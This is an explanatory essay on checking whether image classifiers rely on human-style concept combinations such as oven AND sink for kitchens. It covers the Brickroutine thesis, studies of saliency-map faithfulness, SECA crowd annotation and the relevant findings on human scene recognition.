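# Testing whether a vision model has learned human concept relationships

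## What it means for a classifier to share a human rule

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, such as kitchen, bathroom and office. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of photographs it labels correctly, but high accuracy does not show how the program arrives at its labels. People recognise a kitchen partly from things that belong together in one. A classifier may rely on the same things, or on something else that happens to appear in most pictures of kitchens. To find out which, researchers use photographs in which a person or a labelling program has marked the visible objects, parts and properties, known as annotated images.

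Kitchens and bathrooms both have sinks, so a sink alone does not settle which room a photograph shows. Most people would say that an oven and a sink together indicate a kitchen, since an oven would be odd in a bathroom. *Brickroutine* (Ziengs, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses the two rooms to illustrate how someone might want to check that a classifier relies on the oven and the sink, and that its correct answers are "not merely coincidental".

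Ziengs's vocabulary helps distinguish people's rules from the model's. A *concept* is a visual property, part or object that people can name, such as "oven" or "red crown". Concepts can contain other concepts, as a table contains legs and a top. A *requirement* is a combination of concepts that people say should lead to a class, such as oven AND sink for kitchen. A *mechanism* is the combination that an investigator infers a trained model uses for that class. It is always an approximation, because nothing inside the model is labelled "oven" and the investigator has to describe a pattern of numbers in human words.

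The relationship between concepts here is simple. Oven AND sink requires only that both things be in the picture, whereas Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, reserve the term "relational concept" for comparisons such as "same" or "stronger than".

### What the classifier computes

Most image classifiers are neural networks, formulas with a very large number of adjustable weights. In training, as Stabinger and colleagues describe it, a developer feeds the network images whose class is known, a loss function measures how far each output is from the correct one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the loss slightly smaller. After many repetitions, the network labels most images correctly, including new ones if they resemble the training images. Nobody gives the network a rule about ovens, so it can come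 to rely on any combination of cues that lowers the loss.

For each photograph the network computes one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With three classes,

p(kitchen) = exp(kitchen score) / (exp(kitchen score) + exp(bathroom score) + exp(office score)).

Scores of 4 for kitchen, 2 for bathroom and 1 for office give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the program labels the photograph "kitchen". If a change to the photograph raises the bathroom score to 4 and leaves the other scores alone, the kitchen probability falls to about 49%. Removing an object can therefore lower the probability of "kitchen" even if the object did not count toward the kitchen score, so it matters whether a tester reports scores or probabilities.

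### Rules that fit the same photographs

Two concepts allow only four cases, so anyone can write out a rule over them in full. In the table, "oven alone" means that the result depends only on the oven, and the sink makes no difference.

| Oven in image | Sink in image | Oven AND sink | Oven OR sink | Oven alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |
| yes | no | not kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |
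| no | yes | not kitchen | kitchen | not kitchen |
| no | no | not kitchen | not kitchen | not kitchen |

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100 kitchens, each with an oven and a sink, and 100 bathrooms, each with a sink and no oven. A classifier that identifies kitchens by the rule "oven AND sink" gets all 200 right, and so does one that uses "oven" alone. The test does rule out "oven OR sink", which would label every bathroom a kitchen and score 50%. But it can't distinguish the first two rules, because they give different answers only for images with an oven and no sink, and the test set has none.

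An oven and a sink can each be present or absent, which gives four cases and, with a yes or a no for each, 16 possible rules. The 200 photographs determine the answer in only two of the cases, so four rules fit them: oven AND sink, oven alone, "both or neither", and "an oven, or else no sink". The data don't exclude the last two, though nobody would propose them for a kitchen. With ten concepts there are 1,024 cases, and 2^974 rules would fit a test set that covers 50 of them.

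An image with an oven and no sink distinguishes the rule "oven AND sink" from the rule "oven". One such image is weak evidence, because the classifier may misclassify it for unrelated reasons, like odd lighting. A tester needs many of these images, and has to find them or make them by removing sinks from photographs.

Real kitchens are also less uniform than the invented ones. For *Statistics of high-level scene context* (Greene, 2013), Greene and three other labellers outlined and named 48,167 objects in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene. They marked a sink in 63% of the kitchens and 77% of the bathrooms, which supports the intuition that a sink isn't enough to tell the two apart. Greene defines an object's diagnosticity for a scene category as the probability of that category given that the object is present. Every oven they marked was in a kitchen, so an oven's diagnosticity for kitchens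 is 1.00.

Adding the sink to the rule cannot improve on 1.00, and it would make the rule miss many kitchens. Ovens are not among the ten most frequent kitchen objects, and the tenth, the bowl, appears in only 54% of kitchens. A classifier that applied oven AND sink strictly to the labels would therefore miss at least 46% of the kitchens in the set. Some of those misses may occur because the labellers wrote "stove" for appliances with an oven underneath, but the rule would still miss at least 37% because of missing sinks alone. Cabinets appear in 96% of the kitchens and counters in 94%, so training for accuracy on these pictures would do little to favour oven AND sink.

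Stabinger and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they reviewed how the networks of their day performed on relational tasks. When a network seemed to succeed, flaws in the dataset often made it hard to conclude that it had learned the relation itself.

### Four claims about one oven

A classifier labels a photograph "kitchen", and the photograph shows an oven and a sink. It is easy to slide from there to "the model knows that kitchens have ovens and sinks". The slide runs together four claims that need different evidence:

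1. *The concept is in the image.* An annotator can settle this by looking. It is a fact about the photograph and involves no model.
2. *The model represents the concept.* Some pattern in the network's internal numbers differs reliably between images with an oven and images without one. An investigator can check by training a small second classifier to predict "oven" from those numbers.
3. *The model uses the concept.* The pattern affects the kitchen score, so that a change to the pattern changes the score.
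4. *The model uses the concept in the stated combination.* The oven and the sink together affect the output in the way that the requirement lays down.

A network can represent ovens without using them to recognize kitchens, for instance if "oven" is a separate class on the developer's list. It can also use both ovens and sinks to recognize kitchens without combining them. Suppose an oven adds 3 points to the kitchen score, a sink adds 1, and the network gives the label "kitchen" when the score exceeds 3.5. If ovens and sinks are the only cues, the network gives the label exactly when both are present, as in the AND column of the table. Yet the oven adds 3 points whether or not there is a sink. The *interaction*, which is the response to both together minus their separate effects, is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. If wall cabinets also add 1 point, an oven with cabinets and no sink gets the label too.

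Such a model's labels match the human rule's as long as nothing else in the picture affects them, but the model combines evidence differently. People who write down "oven AND sink" rarely specify whether sharing the rule means giving the same labels or combining evidence in the same way.

### Whether people follow such rules

A model can share a human rule only if people have one. The psychologist Irving Biederman, whose account Greene takes up, proposed three ways someone might recognise a scene at a glance: from one telling object, from global features of the whole view, or from a few related objects and their spatial arrangement. Only the third resembles the rule oven AND sink, and it depends on how the objects are arranged as well as on their presence.

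There is a reasonable case that people use global features to classify scenes. *Superordinate Level Processing Has Priority Over Basic-Level Processing in Scene Gist Recognition* summarises a model in which people sort scenes by properties such as openness and roughness, without needing to recognise any object. Greene's results are mixed. A classifier that used her lists of objects was about as accurate as people but made markedly different mistakes. Another used the objects' number, size and position but not their names. Its mistakes resembled people's when she grouped the scenes into indoor, urban and natural (a correlation of 0.79), but hardly at all for single categories such as kitchen (0.04).

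For rooms, objects do seem to matter. In *Constructing scenes from objects in human occipitotemporal cortex*, MacEvoy and Epstein (2011) used functional magnetic resonance imaging to record people's brain activity while they looked at scenes and at "signature" objects typical of those scenes. The scenes were kitchens, bathrooms, intersections and playgrounds (Sullivan, 2011). In Penn Today's *Penn Researchers Show New Neural Mechanism Responsible for Recognizing Scenes*, Epstein explained that they averaged the activity patterns for a stove and a refrigerator, then compared the result with the pattern for kitchens. The averages predicted the scene patterns well in the lateral occipital cortex, a region that responds to objects, but not in the parahippocampal place area, which responds strongly to scenes.

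Averaging is closer to adding up points than to applying an AND rule, because the stove contributes its half of the average whatever the other object is. The scans do not exclude a later stage in the brain that applies a strict rule to the average. The arrangement of objects seems to matter little in this region. In *Parsing rooms*, activity there did not distinguish normal rooms from rooms with randomly placed objects.

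Brains can also represent information without using it. *Objects sharpen visual scene representations* cites experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the lateral occipital cortex selectively impaired object recognition, while stimulation of a scene region impaired scene recognition. The object region may therefore carry information about kitchens that people don't need in order to recognise a kitchen.

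Gagne and MacEvoy (2014), in *Do Simultaneously Viewed Objects Influence Scene Recognition Individually or as Groups?*, tested something close to the AND question in people. If objects influence viewers individually, a beach ball and a shopping cart shown together should each bias them toward its own scene, but if objects work as a group, a mismatched pair like this should not bias them toward any particular scene. Twenty students saw two objects for 80 milliseconds, then a scrambled image, then a scene for 80 milliseconds, and typed what the scene was. Pairs that did not fit the scene reduced accuracy about equally whether or not the two objects belonged together, which favours individual influence. The kinds of error, however, favour group influence. After related pairs, 30 of 81 errors (37.0%) named the scene the objects came from, compared with 21 of 99 (21.2%) after unrelated pairs,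 even though each unrelated pair could suggest two scenes.

A second experiment with 18 students, on kitchens, bathrooms, offices and gyms, found a similar trend, but the direct comparison was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.077). Gagne and MacEvoy do not claim full proof and acknowledge that the associations of two unrelated objects might simply have cancelled each other out.

*Investigating the Impact of the Missing Significant Objects in Scene Recognition* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that comes closest to running the truth table on people. Fourteen volunteers viewed images of kitchens, bathrooms, intersections and playgrounds in four versions: intact, with either one of two important objects masked, and with both masked. Their accuracy fell as more objects were masked. This fits poorly with a strict AND, under which masking the first object should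 cause the entire drop in accuracy.

The brain scans from the same experiment give uncertain support for AND. From activity in the lateral occipital cortex, a program identified the scene category 49% of the time for intact pictures, against 25% by chance, and did no better than chance when a single object was masked. But accuracy fell similarly in the early visual cortex, which handles simple visual features, from 51% to 28%, so the masks may have disturbed the picture more than its meaning. Gu and colleagues also report the two one-object versions together, so we cannot tell from their results whether one object mattered more than the other.

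People know which objects go together. Greene cites about a dozen studies, including two by Võ and Henderson, for the generally accepted finding that an object helps people recognise a scene it fits. *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics* reports that how often an object occurs with others in real scenes predicts how scene regions in the brain respond when people see that object alone. Someone looking at an oven by itself may already be responding to the kitchen that usually surrounds it, which makes it harder to separate "oven alone" from "oven AND sink" in people.

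An older reason to doubt strict conditions comes from the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, who argued in the 1970s that the members of many everyday categories resemble one another in overlapping ways, with few or no features that every member has. Some members are also better examples than others. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and a camping kitchen with a gas ring and a bucket is a poor example of a kitchen but still a kitchen. Some categories do have strict conditions (a triangle has three sides), but rooms are not obviously among them. On Rosch's view, an oven and a sink are typical features that each make "kitchen" a better description, but a person can still call a room a kitchen if either is missing.

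"Oven AND sink" is a hypothesis about how people recognize kitchens, and it is probably false as a strict rule. People classified some pictures in Greene's collection as kitchens even though no sink was marked in them. If a classifier calls a room with an oven but no sink a kitchen, the rule may be wrong. A tester can check by showing people the same picture and asking them what room it is.

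## Comparing expert requirements with annotated heatmaps: Brickroutine

Brickroutine is a program for comparing the concepts that experts expect a classifier to rely on with the parts of each photograph that appear to affect its output. Ziengs designed and tested it for his thesis, extending an earlier method called SECA. Experts write down requirements such as oven AND sink. For each photograph, the program produces a *heatmap*, an overlay marking the pixels that a mathematical method rates as important for the prediction. An annotator then names what the marked pixels show, and those names make up the inferred mechanism. Ziengs treats the share of photographs whose mechanism agrees with a requirement as a sign of how far the model "reasons like a human would". *A System for Model Diagnosis centered around Human Computation*, a related thesis from Delft, uses the same approach.

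### From requirement to mechanism

An expert first enters a list of requirements for each class. Each requirement is a set of concepts with a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the likelihood that a member of the class shows all of those concepts. For kitchens, the list might contain "oven, sink" with a weight of 0.8 and "cabinets, counter" with a weight of 0.6.

An annotator then goes through the photographs without their heatmaps. The screen shows one requirement at a time, starting with the highest weight, and the annotator clicks "yes" at the first one whose concepts all appear in the picture. The program then moves to the next photograph, so it stores at most one requirement per photograph, even when several fit.

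Photographs with a stored requirement go on to the heatmap stage, where the annotator decides whether the heatmap highlights every concept in the requirement. If it does, the annotator also notes whether it covers them entirely, because partial coverage might mean that the classifier responds to something smaller, such as an oven's door. If the heatmap misses a required concept, the annotator enters a custom mechanism by ticking concepts on a list or typing new ones. The list contains every concept from that class's requirements, which saves typing but also shows annotators the expected answers when they are supposed to report what the heatmap shows.

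Afterwards the expert can correct the requirements. The program shows how many photographs contained each requirement and how many heatmaps matched it, and suggests reviewing those where the two numbers differ. If the expert rewrites a requirement, the program clears the annotations of the photographs that had it, because nobody has checked them against the new wording. Ziengs also built a step for photographs that meet no requirement, where the user adds a requirement or marks the photograph as unusable, but he left this step out of his experiments. An overview screen then sorts the mechanisms by class, correct or wrong prediction, and match or mismatch.

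The program makes heatmaps for a single network design, Inception V3, using a gradient method that Karen Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output for a class changes when the pixel's value changes slightly:

gradient at pixel i = ∂(output for the class) / ∂(value of pixel i).

Pixels with a large gradient appear bright. Ziengs computes the gradient for the class that the network predicted, even when that prediction is wrong. He mentions the softmax layer but doesn't make clear whether he takes the gradient of the class's score or of its probability.

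### What counts as a match

Suppose the stored requirement is "oven, sink" and the heatmap highlights an oven, a sink and a chair. The annotator only has to confirm that the heatmap highlights all the required concepts. The photograph counts as a match because {oven, sink} is a subset of {oven, sink, chair}, and the program keeps no record of the chair.

Suppose the expert also listed "oven, sink, cabinets" with a higher weight, and the photograph shows all three. The program stores that requirement instead. The heatmap misses the cabinets, so the annotator answers "no" and enters the custom mechanism "chair, oven, sink". The program then looks for another requirement that fits. It sorts each requirement's concepts alphabetically, joins them into a string and compares the strings. "Chair, oven, sink" differs from "oven, sink", so it finds no match. The same heatmap therefore passes or fails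 depending on which requirement came up first.

Both standards have drawbacks. A heatmap that highlights the whole room passes every subset check, while one that highlights a single patch of floor by mistake fails an exact match. Ziengs also points out that the program counts a heatmap as a complete failure even if it misses only one required concept.

His own annotations seem to lean toward the strict standard. For the tench class, a freshwater fish, the longest requirement was "olive skin, dark rounded fins, red eye". Three tench heatmaps highlighted all of those concepts plus something else, such as a person. Under the subset rule, they would meet every tench requirement except "lateral line", but his tables record them as mismatches.

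An expert's list can also be easier to satisfy than its longest entry suggests. If the list for kitchens includes both "oven, sink" and "oven", any picture with an oven satisfies the list, with or without a sink. The eight tench requirements include four single concepts, and together the eight are equivalent to "olive skin OR dark rounded fins OR red eye OR lateral line". A high match rate for such a list would not show that the network needs any combination. A reader has to look at the matches for each requirement separately to learn about combinations.

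### Right and wrong labels, matches and mismatches

The overview screen shows four kinds of result. If the network labels a kitchen correctly and the heatmap matches the expert's requirement, "oven, sink", the result is consistent with the network and the expert using the same rule. If the label is correct but the heatmap highlights only the floor tiles, the network may be using a *shortcut*, a cue that gives the right label on the available pictures but isn't the one people intend. Alternatively, the expert's list may have left out a good way to recognise a kitchen.

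A wrong label with a match is harder to interpret. Suppose the network labels a kitchen "bathroom", and the heatmap highlights the oven and the sink. The requirement may not be enough to distinguish kitchens from other rooms. Or the oven may stand out because it counts against "bathroom", the class for which the program computed the heatmap. A heatmap shows whether an object raised or lowered the score for that class only if it separates positive from negative influence. A wrong label with a mismatch gives a developer a possible cause to investigate, such as a mirror that stands out in a kitchen labelled "bathroom".

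### Lobsters, sharks and tench

Ziengs first tried the program on a network that performed well. He took 300 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, with 100 each of American lobsters, great white sharks and tench. An Inception V3 network trained on ImageNet labelled all of them correctly. He worked in four rounds and revised the requirements between rounds. The table shows how many heatmaps matched a requirement as the number of photographs per class grew.

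| Class | First 20 | First 40 | First 60 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lobster | 9 (45%) | 28 (70%) | 44 (73%) | 71 (71%) |
| Great white shark | 8 (40%) | 17 (43%) | 22 (37%) | 41 (41%) |
| Tench | 16 (80%) | 25 (63%) | 38 (63%) | 60 (60%) |

The annotator found a requirement in 96 of the lobster photographs, 80 of the shark photographs and 89 of the tench photographs. This took 623 annotation steps over 103 minutes, or about ten seconds a step. Ziengs writes that the work produced mechanisms for 149 images, and he uses that number to calculate an average of 4.2 steps per image. But he doesn't explain where the 149 comes from. The matches in his results table add up to 172, and 265 photographs went through the heatmap stage. The average over all 300 photographs is about 2.1 steps.

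He considers two rounds sufficient because the most common mechanisms and the match rates changed little after the first 45 minutes. Of the 104 matches after three rounds, 85 were for requirements that combined at least two concepts, such as "claw, carapace".

The annotator found none of the listed requirements in 35 of the 300 photographs, which dropped out before the heatmap stage. The network still labelled all 35 correctly, so it did not need the experts' combinations to be present in those pictures. This evidence comes only from the photographs and the labels, so it does not depend on whether the heatmaps are reliable.

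### Requirements that follow the heatmaps

Between rounds, Ziengs changed the requirements to fit what he saw. The first lobster heatmaps rarely covered the whole "red shell" but often covered the section from the eyes to the start of the tail, so he replaced "red shell" with "carapace", the name for that section. After the second round he added "claw texture", because the highlights covered only part of the claw. Shark heatmaps highlighted eyes and nostrils, so he added those to the shark requirements. He did not change the concepts for tench.

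Agreement then depended largely on the new concepts. After three rounds, 57 of the 66 lobster and shark matches involved at least one concept that he had introduced after seeing heatmaps. (The appendix also has a list for the fourth round, but it repeats the third round's.) After the first rewrite, the match rate rose from 45% to 70% for lobster, fell from 80% to 63% for tench, and barely changed for shark. Rewriting therefore did not always increase agreement, and some of these changes could be due to chance because each round used 20 new photographs per class.

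This procedure has a reasonable defence. A carapace is a real part of a lobster, and an expert who wrote "red shell" might accept "carapace" as the more exact word. Ziengs also rejected some candidates. He did not add "human" to the tench requirements, although people, apparently mostly anglers, stood out in 8 of the 17 tench heatmaps that failed to match by the third round. The revised lists also still produced matches on new photographs. In the last two rounds, with the wording fixed, 43 of 60 new lobsters, 24 of 60 sharks and 35 of 60 tench matched.

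The new photographs confirm that the revised lists describe the heatmaps, but not that the network shares the expert's original rule. If kitchen heatmaps kept highlighting ovens and wall cabinets, for example, the expert might change "oven, sink" to "oven, cabinets", because cabinets belong in kitchens. The program would then report agreement on a rule that nobody had proposed at the start. A tester could guard against this by reporting matches against both the original and revised lists. A second expert who has not seen any heatmaps could also judge whether people would use the new rule.

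### Birds with planted biases

For the second experiment, Ziengs used a network that he expected to make mistakes. It had been trained on ImageNet and then on 100 photographs of each of ten kinds of bird. This second set of photographs included deliberate biases. Most gila woodpeckers appeared with a cactus, for example, and all the pine grosbeaks were pink males, though the test set also included orange females. The 494 test photographs were more varied, and the network labelled 386 of them correctly (78%).

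In the first round, the annotator found a requirement in 99 of 100 photographs, but only 8 heatmaps matched a requirement. Trees, sky and water kept appearing in the highlighted areas. After all four rounds, 57 of the 484 photographs that reached the heatmap stage had a match. The work took 195 minutes, largely because the annotator often had to enter a custom mechanism.

Sorting the mechanisms in his final list by whether the label was right gives these counts:

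| | Match | Mismatch | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 44 | 336 | 11.6% |
| Wrong label | 13 | 91 | 12.5% |

Heatmaps matched an expert requirement about as often when the network was wrong as when it was right. For gila woodpeckers, all three matches came from photographs the network had mislabelled. Ziengs concludes that the match rate is a poor measure for this kind of investigation, and that a developer could have skipped the requirement stage and gone straight to annotating heatmaps.

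The annotations were more useful for finding possible shortcuts. "Cactus" appears in the mechanisms of 13 of the 25 correctly labelled gila woodpeckers and none of the 25 mislabelled ones. "Tree" appears for only 2 of the 25 correctly labelled gila woodpeckers, but for 8 of the 11 that the network mistook for downy woodpeckers and 28 of the 45 correctly labelled downy woodpeckers. These counts would give a developer good reason to suspect that the network was using the background.

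They don't prove it, though. Ziengs doesn't report how many of the mislabelled gila woodpeckers were photographed with a cactus. If none were, no heatmap could have highlighted one. The network's better record on cactus pictures would still be suspicious, but the cause could be something that often appears with cacti, such as open sky.

He had written down seven expectations about the network's behaviour and judged four confirmed after the first round and six after the second. Most of them are about which birds the network would confuse and have little to do with heatmaps. The one that failed was that the network would confuse downy and hairy woodpeckers only with each other. He acknowledges that the list of predictions had revealed the problem before anyone annotated a picture. He counted the same expectation for lesser and American goldfinches as confirmed, although the network labelled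 one lesser goldfinch a hairy woodpecker and one American goldfinch a pine grosbeak. Only one person annotated each photograph, and he reports no check by someone unaware of the planted biases.

### One heatmap, several rules

Even a perfect heatmap would not show which rule a network uses to recognize a kitchen. Let o and s be numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how strongly the network detects an oven and a sink, and suppose both are 0.9. The table gives three simple ways to combine them into a kitchen score, and the gradient of each score with respect to o and s.

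| Rule | Kitchen score | Gradient for oven | Gradient for sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | o × s | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| OR | o + s − o × s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adding points | o + s | 1 | 1 |

The gradients differ in size, but Ziengs reads his heatmaps as showing the *relative* importance of pixels. Read this way, the heatmaps for all three rules look the same, with the oven and the sink equally bright. If a network used only the oven, its gradient for the sink would be zero. A faithful heatmap can therefore rule out that possibility for this photograph, which the 200 test photographs of kitchens and bathrooms could not do, but it still can't distinguish AND from OR.

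Brickroutine sends a photograph to the heatmap stage only if it contains all the concepts in at least one requirement. If "oven, sink" is the only requirement for kitchens, the program leaves out the photographs that could help distinguish between the rules, such as one with an oven and no sink.

### Whether the heatmaps describe the network

The comparison also depends on the heatmap's *faithfulness*. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every image region that substantially influences the output, and no others. An annotator cannot judge this by eye, because a heatmap that outlines the oven and the sink looks convincing whether or not the network used them.

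Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back toward the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised more than 95% of its training set but did no better than chance on new images, so a useful heatmap should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

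Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights did. Other methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, people could still make out the shape of a bird after several blocks of an Inception V3 network had random weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down. Integrated gradients in effect multiplies the gradients by the image, so shapes from the image appear in the map.

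Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. They warned that confirmation bias may lead a viewer who sees the expected object outlined to accept the heatmap as an explanation. An annotator who has just read "oven, sink" and then looks for both in a heatmap seems especially prone to this bias.

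These results are fairly encouraging for Brickroutine, which uses plain gradients and the same network design. But passing both tests is weak evidence, because a method that used the network's weights to generate a random pattern would also pass and explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) again found plain gradients among the methods that responded most to randomised weights, but cautions that "this does not imply that they are faithful".

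Gradients also have a known weakness called saturation. In the OR example, if both detections reach 1, both gradients fall to zero, because a slight change to one object doesn't affect the score while the other is present. A heatmap could then leave out both objects, even though the score would drop to zero if both disappeared.

The main objection to the tests themselves came from *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021), which argued that the choice of images had biased the results. If an image shows one centred digit on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a heatmap that highlights the digit, and for the trained network that would be correct. Similar heatmaps would then not be evidence for or against the method.

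To get around this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew which part of the image held the right answer. In one, they placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups, here the espresso. It reached about 77% accuracy. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random network. On tasks like these, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, did as well as plain gradients, which had passed it. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap has to depend on the model, but they argue that the 2018 test may be too weak to show which methods are better.

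Their example supports using heatmaps for some purposes, since the method found the relevant object when there was only one. It offers less support for using them to test oven AND sink, which depends on how two objects work together.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the similarity of two heatmaps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that in the 2018 results, some numerical measures detected a change between heatmaps that looked much the same. *Playing the network backward* cites 2023 work which found that similarity scores can stay deceptively high when a tester randomises the network from the top down, because traces of the input image survive. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's heatmaps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their brightest tenths overlapped by only about 11%, close to the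 10% expected by chance.

The tests are still in common use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new type of network, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used a version of it to compare smaller and larger models. As its title indicates, bigger networks don't reliably produce heatmaps that pick out objects more precisely. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test only as a supplementary check because of its known shortcomings. The test still exposed a problem with one method, SplitLRP, whose heatmaps barely changed when the last three layers were given random weights (rank correlation of about 1.00).

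Results for the same method can also vary between studies. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, produced substantially different heatmaps in the shuffled-label test of Adebayo and colleagues. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, its heatmaps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the classifier layer's weights were randomised, while Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when the randomisation reached earlier layers. Developers should therefore test the method on their own network rather than rely on results from 2018.

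Researchers can also check a heatmap by altering the pixels it marks and seeing how the model's output changes. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the results depend on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true class.

Brickroutine includes no check of this kind, and Ziengs gives no baseline for his match rates. A tester could get one by mixing in heatmaps from a network with random weights, without telling the annotator which are which. If the annotator reported "oven, sink" for the random network almost as often as for the trained one, the matches would mostly reflect what is in the photographs and what the annotator expected to find.

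## Asking crowds what a model uses and what it should know

Ziengs had one annotator per photograph, working from an expert's list. In SECA, the method he extended, many paid workers use their own words to name whatever a heatmap highlights, and statistical analysis finds the concepts that accompany each prediction. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) designed SECA in *What do You Mean?* to answer questions about several concepts at once. A developer can ask whether a network recognizes ambulances by "cross sign AND flash light" or by the blue sky behind them, or can start without a hypothesis and ask for the strongest associations between concepts and predictions.

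### From heatmaps to a table

SECA takes a random sample of photographs and makes a SmoothGrad heatmap for each. Workers draw a box around every highlighted thing and type what it is and what it looks like, such as "hair", "black" and "short". Several workers see each photograph, and SECA discards the answers of those who rushed.

A program then merges the workers' words for the same concept, such as "belly" and "stomach". It corrects spelling, converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word in text, and groups words with similar lists. The result is a table with one row per photograph and one column per concept. A cell holds 1 if someone named the concept in the highlighted area and 0 otherwise. Pairs such as "orange cross" get their own column, so a developer can check whether the cross matters or only the colour.

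A 0 can mean that the photograph contains no oven, that the heatmap missed the oven, or that the workers failed to name it. SECA also makes columns for absent concepts, such as NOT oven, and these are ambiguous in the same way.

For each column, a chi-square test checks whether the concept and the prediction could be unrelated. SECA keeps the concept if a link at least this strong would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Cramér's V then measures the strength of the link from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For one concept and two classes,

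V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where a and b count the photographs with the concept that the network put in the first and second class, and c and d count those without it. SECA then joins pairs of significant concepts with AND and tests the pairs too.

### Support, confidence and lift

Longer combinations come from association rule mining, which searches a table for "if these, then that" patterns. SECA uses the Apriori algorithm. It starts with common single concepts and builds up, since a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. Three numbers describe a rule such as "oven AND sink, therefore predicted kitchen":

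- *Support* is the share of all photographs that have both the highlighted concepts and the prediction.
- *Confidence* is the share of photographs with those concepts highlighted that also have the prediction.
- *Lift* is the confidence divided by the share of all photographs with the prediction. A lift of 1 means no association.

The counts in this table are invented.

| Highlighted | Predicted kitchen | Predicted another room | Total |
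|---|---|---|---|
| Oven and sink | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Oven, no sink | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sink, no oven | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Neither | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

For "oven AND sink, therefore predicted kitchen", the support is 18/100 = 0.18, the confidence is 18/20 = 0.90 and the lift is 0.90/0.40 = 2.25. These values are not good evidence for the human rule, because "oven, therefore predicted kitchen" has the same confidence (27/30 = 0.90) and the same lift without the sink. A developer should therefore compare a mined combination with every shorter rule inside it before concluding that the network needs the whole combination. Cramér's V favors the simpler rule here, at 0.67 for the oven and 0.51 for the pair, because the pair leaves out the nine predicted kitchens where the oven stood out but the sink did not.

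Lift also favours rare combinations. If a concept is highlighted in only one photograph, and the network classified that photograph as a kitchen, the concept has a confidence of 1 and a lift of 2.5, the maximum for this table. Users can set a minimum support to exclude such rules, but this may also exclude real ones. In SECA's fish experiment, "tench head AND tench body AND tench fin" had one of the highest lifts but appeared only when the minimum support was below 0.2.

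None of these numbers measures what the model uses. Suppose a network responds only to wall cabinets, but its heatmaps spill over onto the oven and sink below. The mined rule could have a high lift even if removing both objects would leave the label unchanged. Something like this happened when Balayn and colleagues stamped text onto photographs of pedestrians. "Coat" was significantly associated with the prediction (V = 0.19), which they attribute to the coats being next to the text. Only the heatmap connects the table to the inside of the network, so if it highlights everything, the rules just describe which objects occur in which rooms.

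### Recovering planted rules

Balayn and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data to test SECA against known answers. They used two networks, Inception V3 and VGG16, on three tasks: labelling pedestrians male or female (49,000 photographs), telling lobsters, sharks and tench apart (4,500), and telling ambulances from moving vans (3,000). They took a training accuracy near 1 as a sign that the network had learned the shortcut. This is at most suggestive, because a network can also reach that accuracy by memorising its training set, as one did when Adebayo and colleagues trained it on shuffled labels.

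The simplest shortcut was a date stamped on the women's pictures and a date with a time on the men's. SECA found "hour" and "minute", with a V of 0.93. A harder shortcut resembled the oven-and-sink problem. Every picture had a date, but women's pictures had both a time and a city or neither, while men's had only one of the two. Neither the time nor the city alone distinguishes the two groups. If the four cases are equally common and the network follows the rule perfectly, each case should have a V of about 0.58. SECA found the right combinations, with values from 0.45 to 0.50.

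This is the best evidence that SECA can detect a combination, but the result is puzzling. As Balayn and colleagues describe it, SECA pairs concepts that are significant on their own, and in a perfectly balanced set neither the time nor the city would be significant. The pairs may have passed because the sample or the heatmaps were uneven, and a developer can't count on that with a real network.

With vehicles, SECA linked stripes to ambulances but "stripes AND NOT light" to vans (V = 0.44). The fish results are less clear than the paper's text suggests. Balayn and colleagues expected extra training on the three classes alone to push the network toward backgrounds. After that training, SECA found water (0.70), grass (0.58), trees (0.47) and plates (0.35). They write that these concepts were not relevant for the original network, but their results table lists water at 0.60 and white plates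 at 0.31 for that network, so only grass and trees are new.

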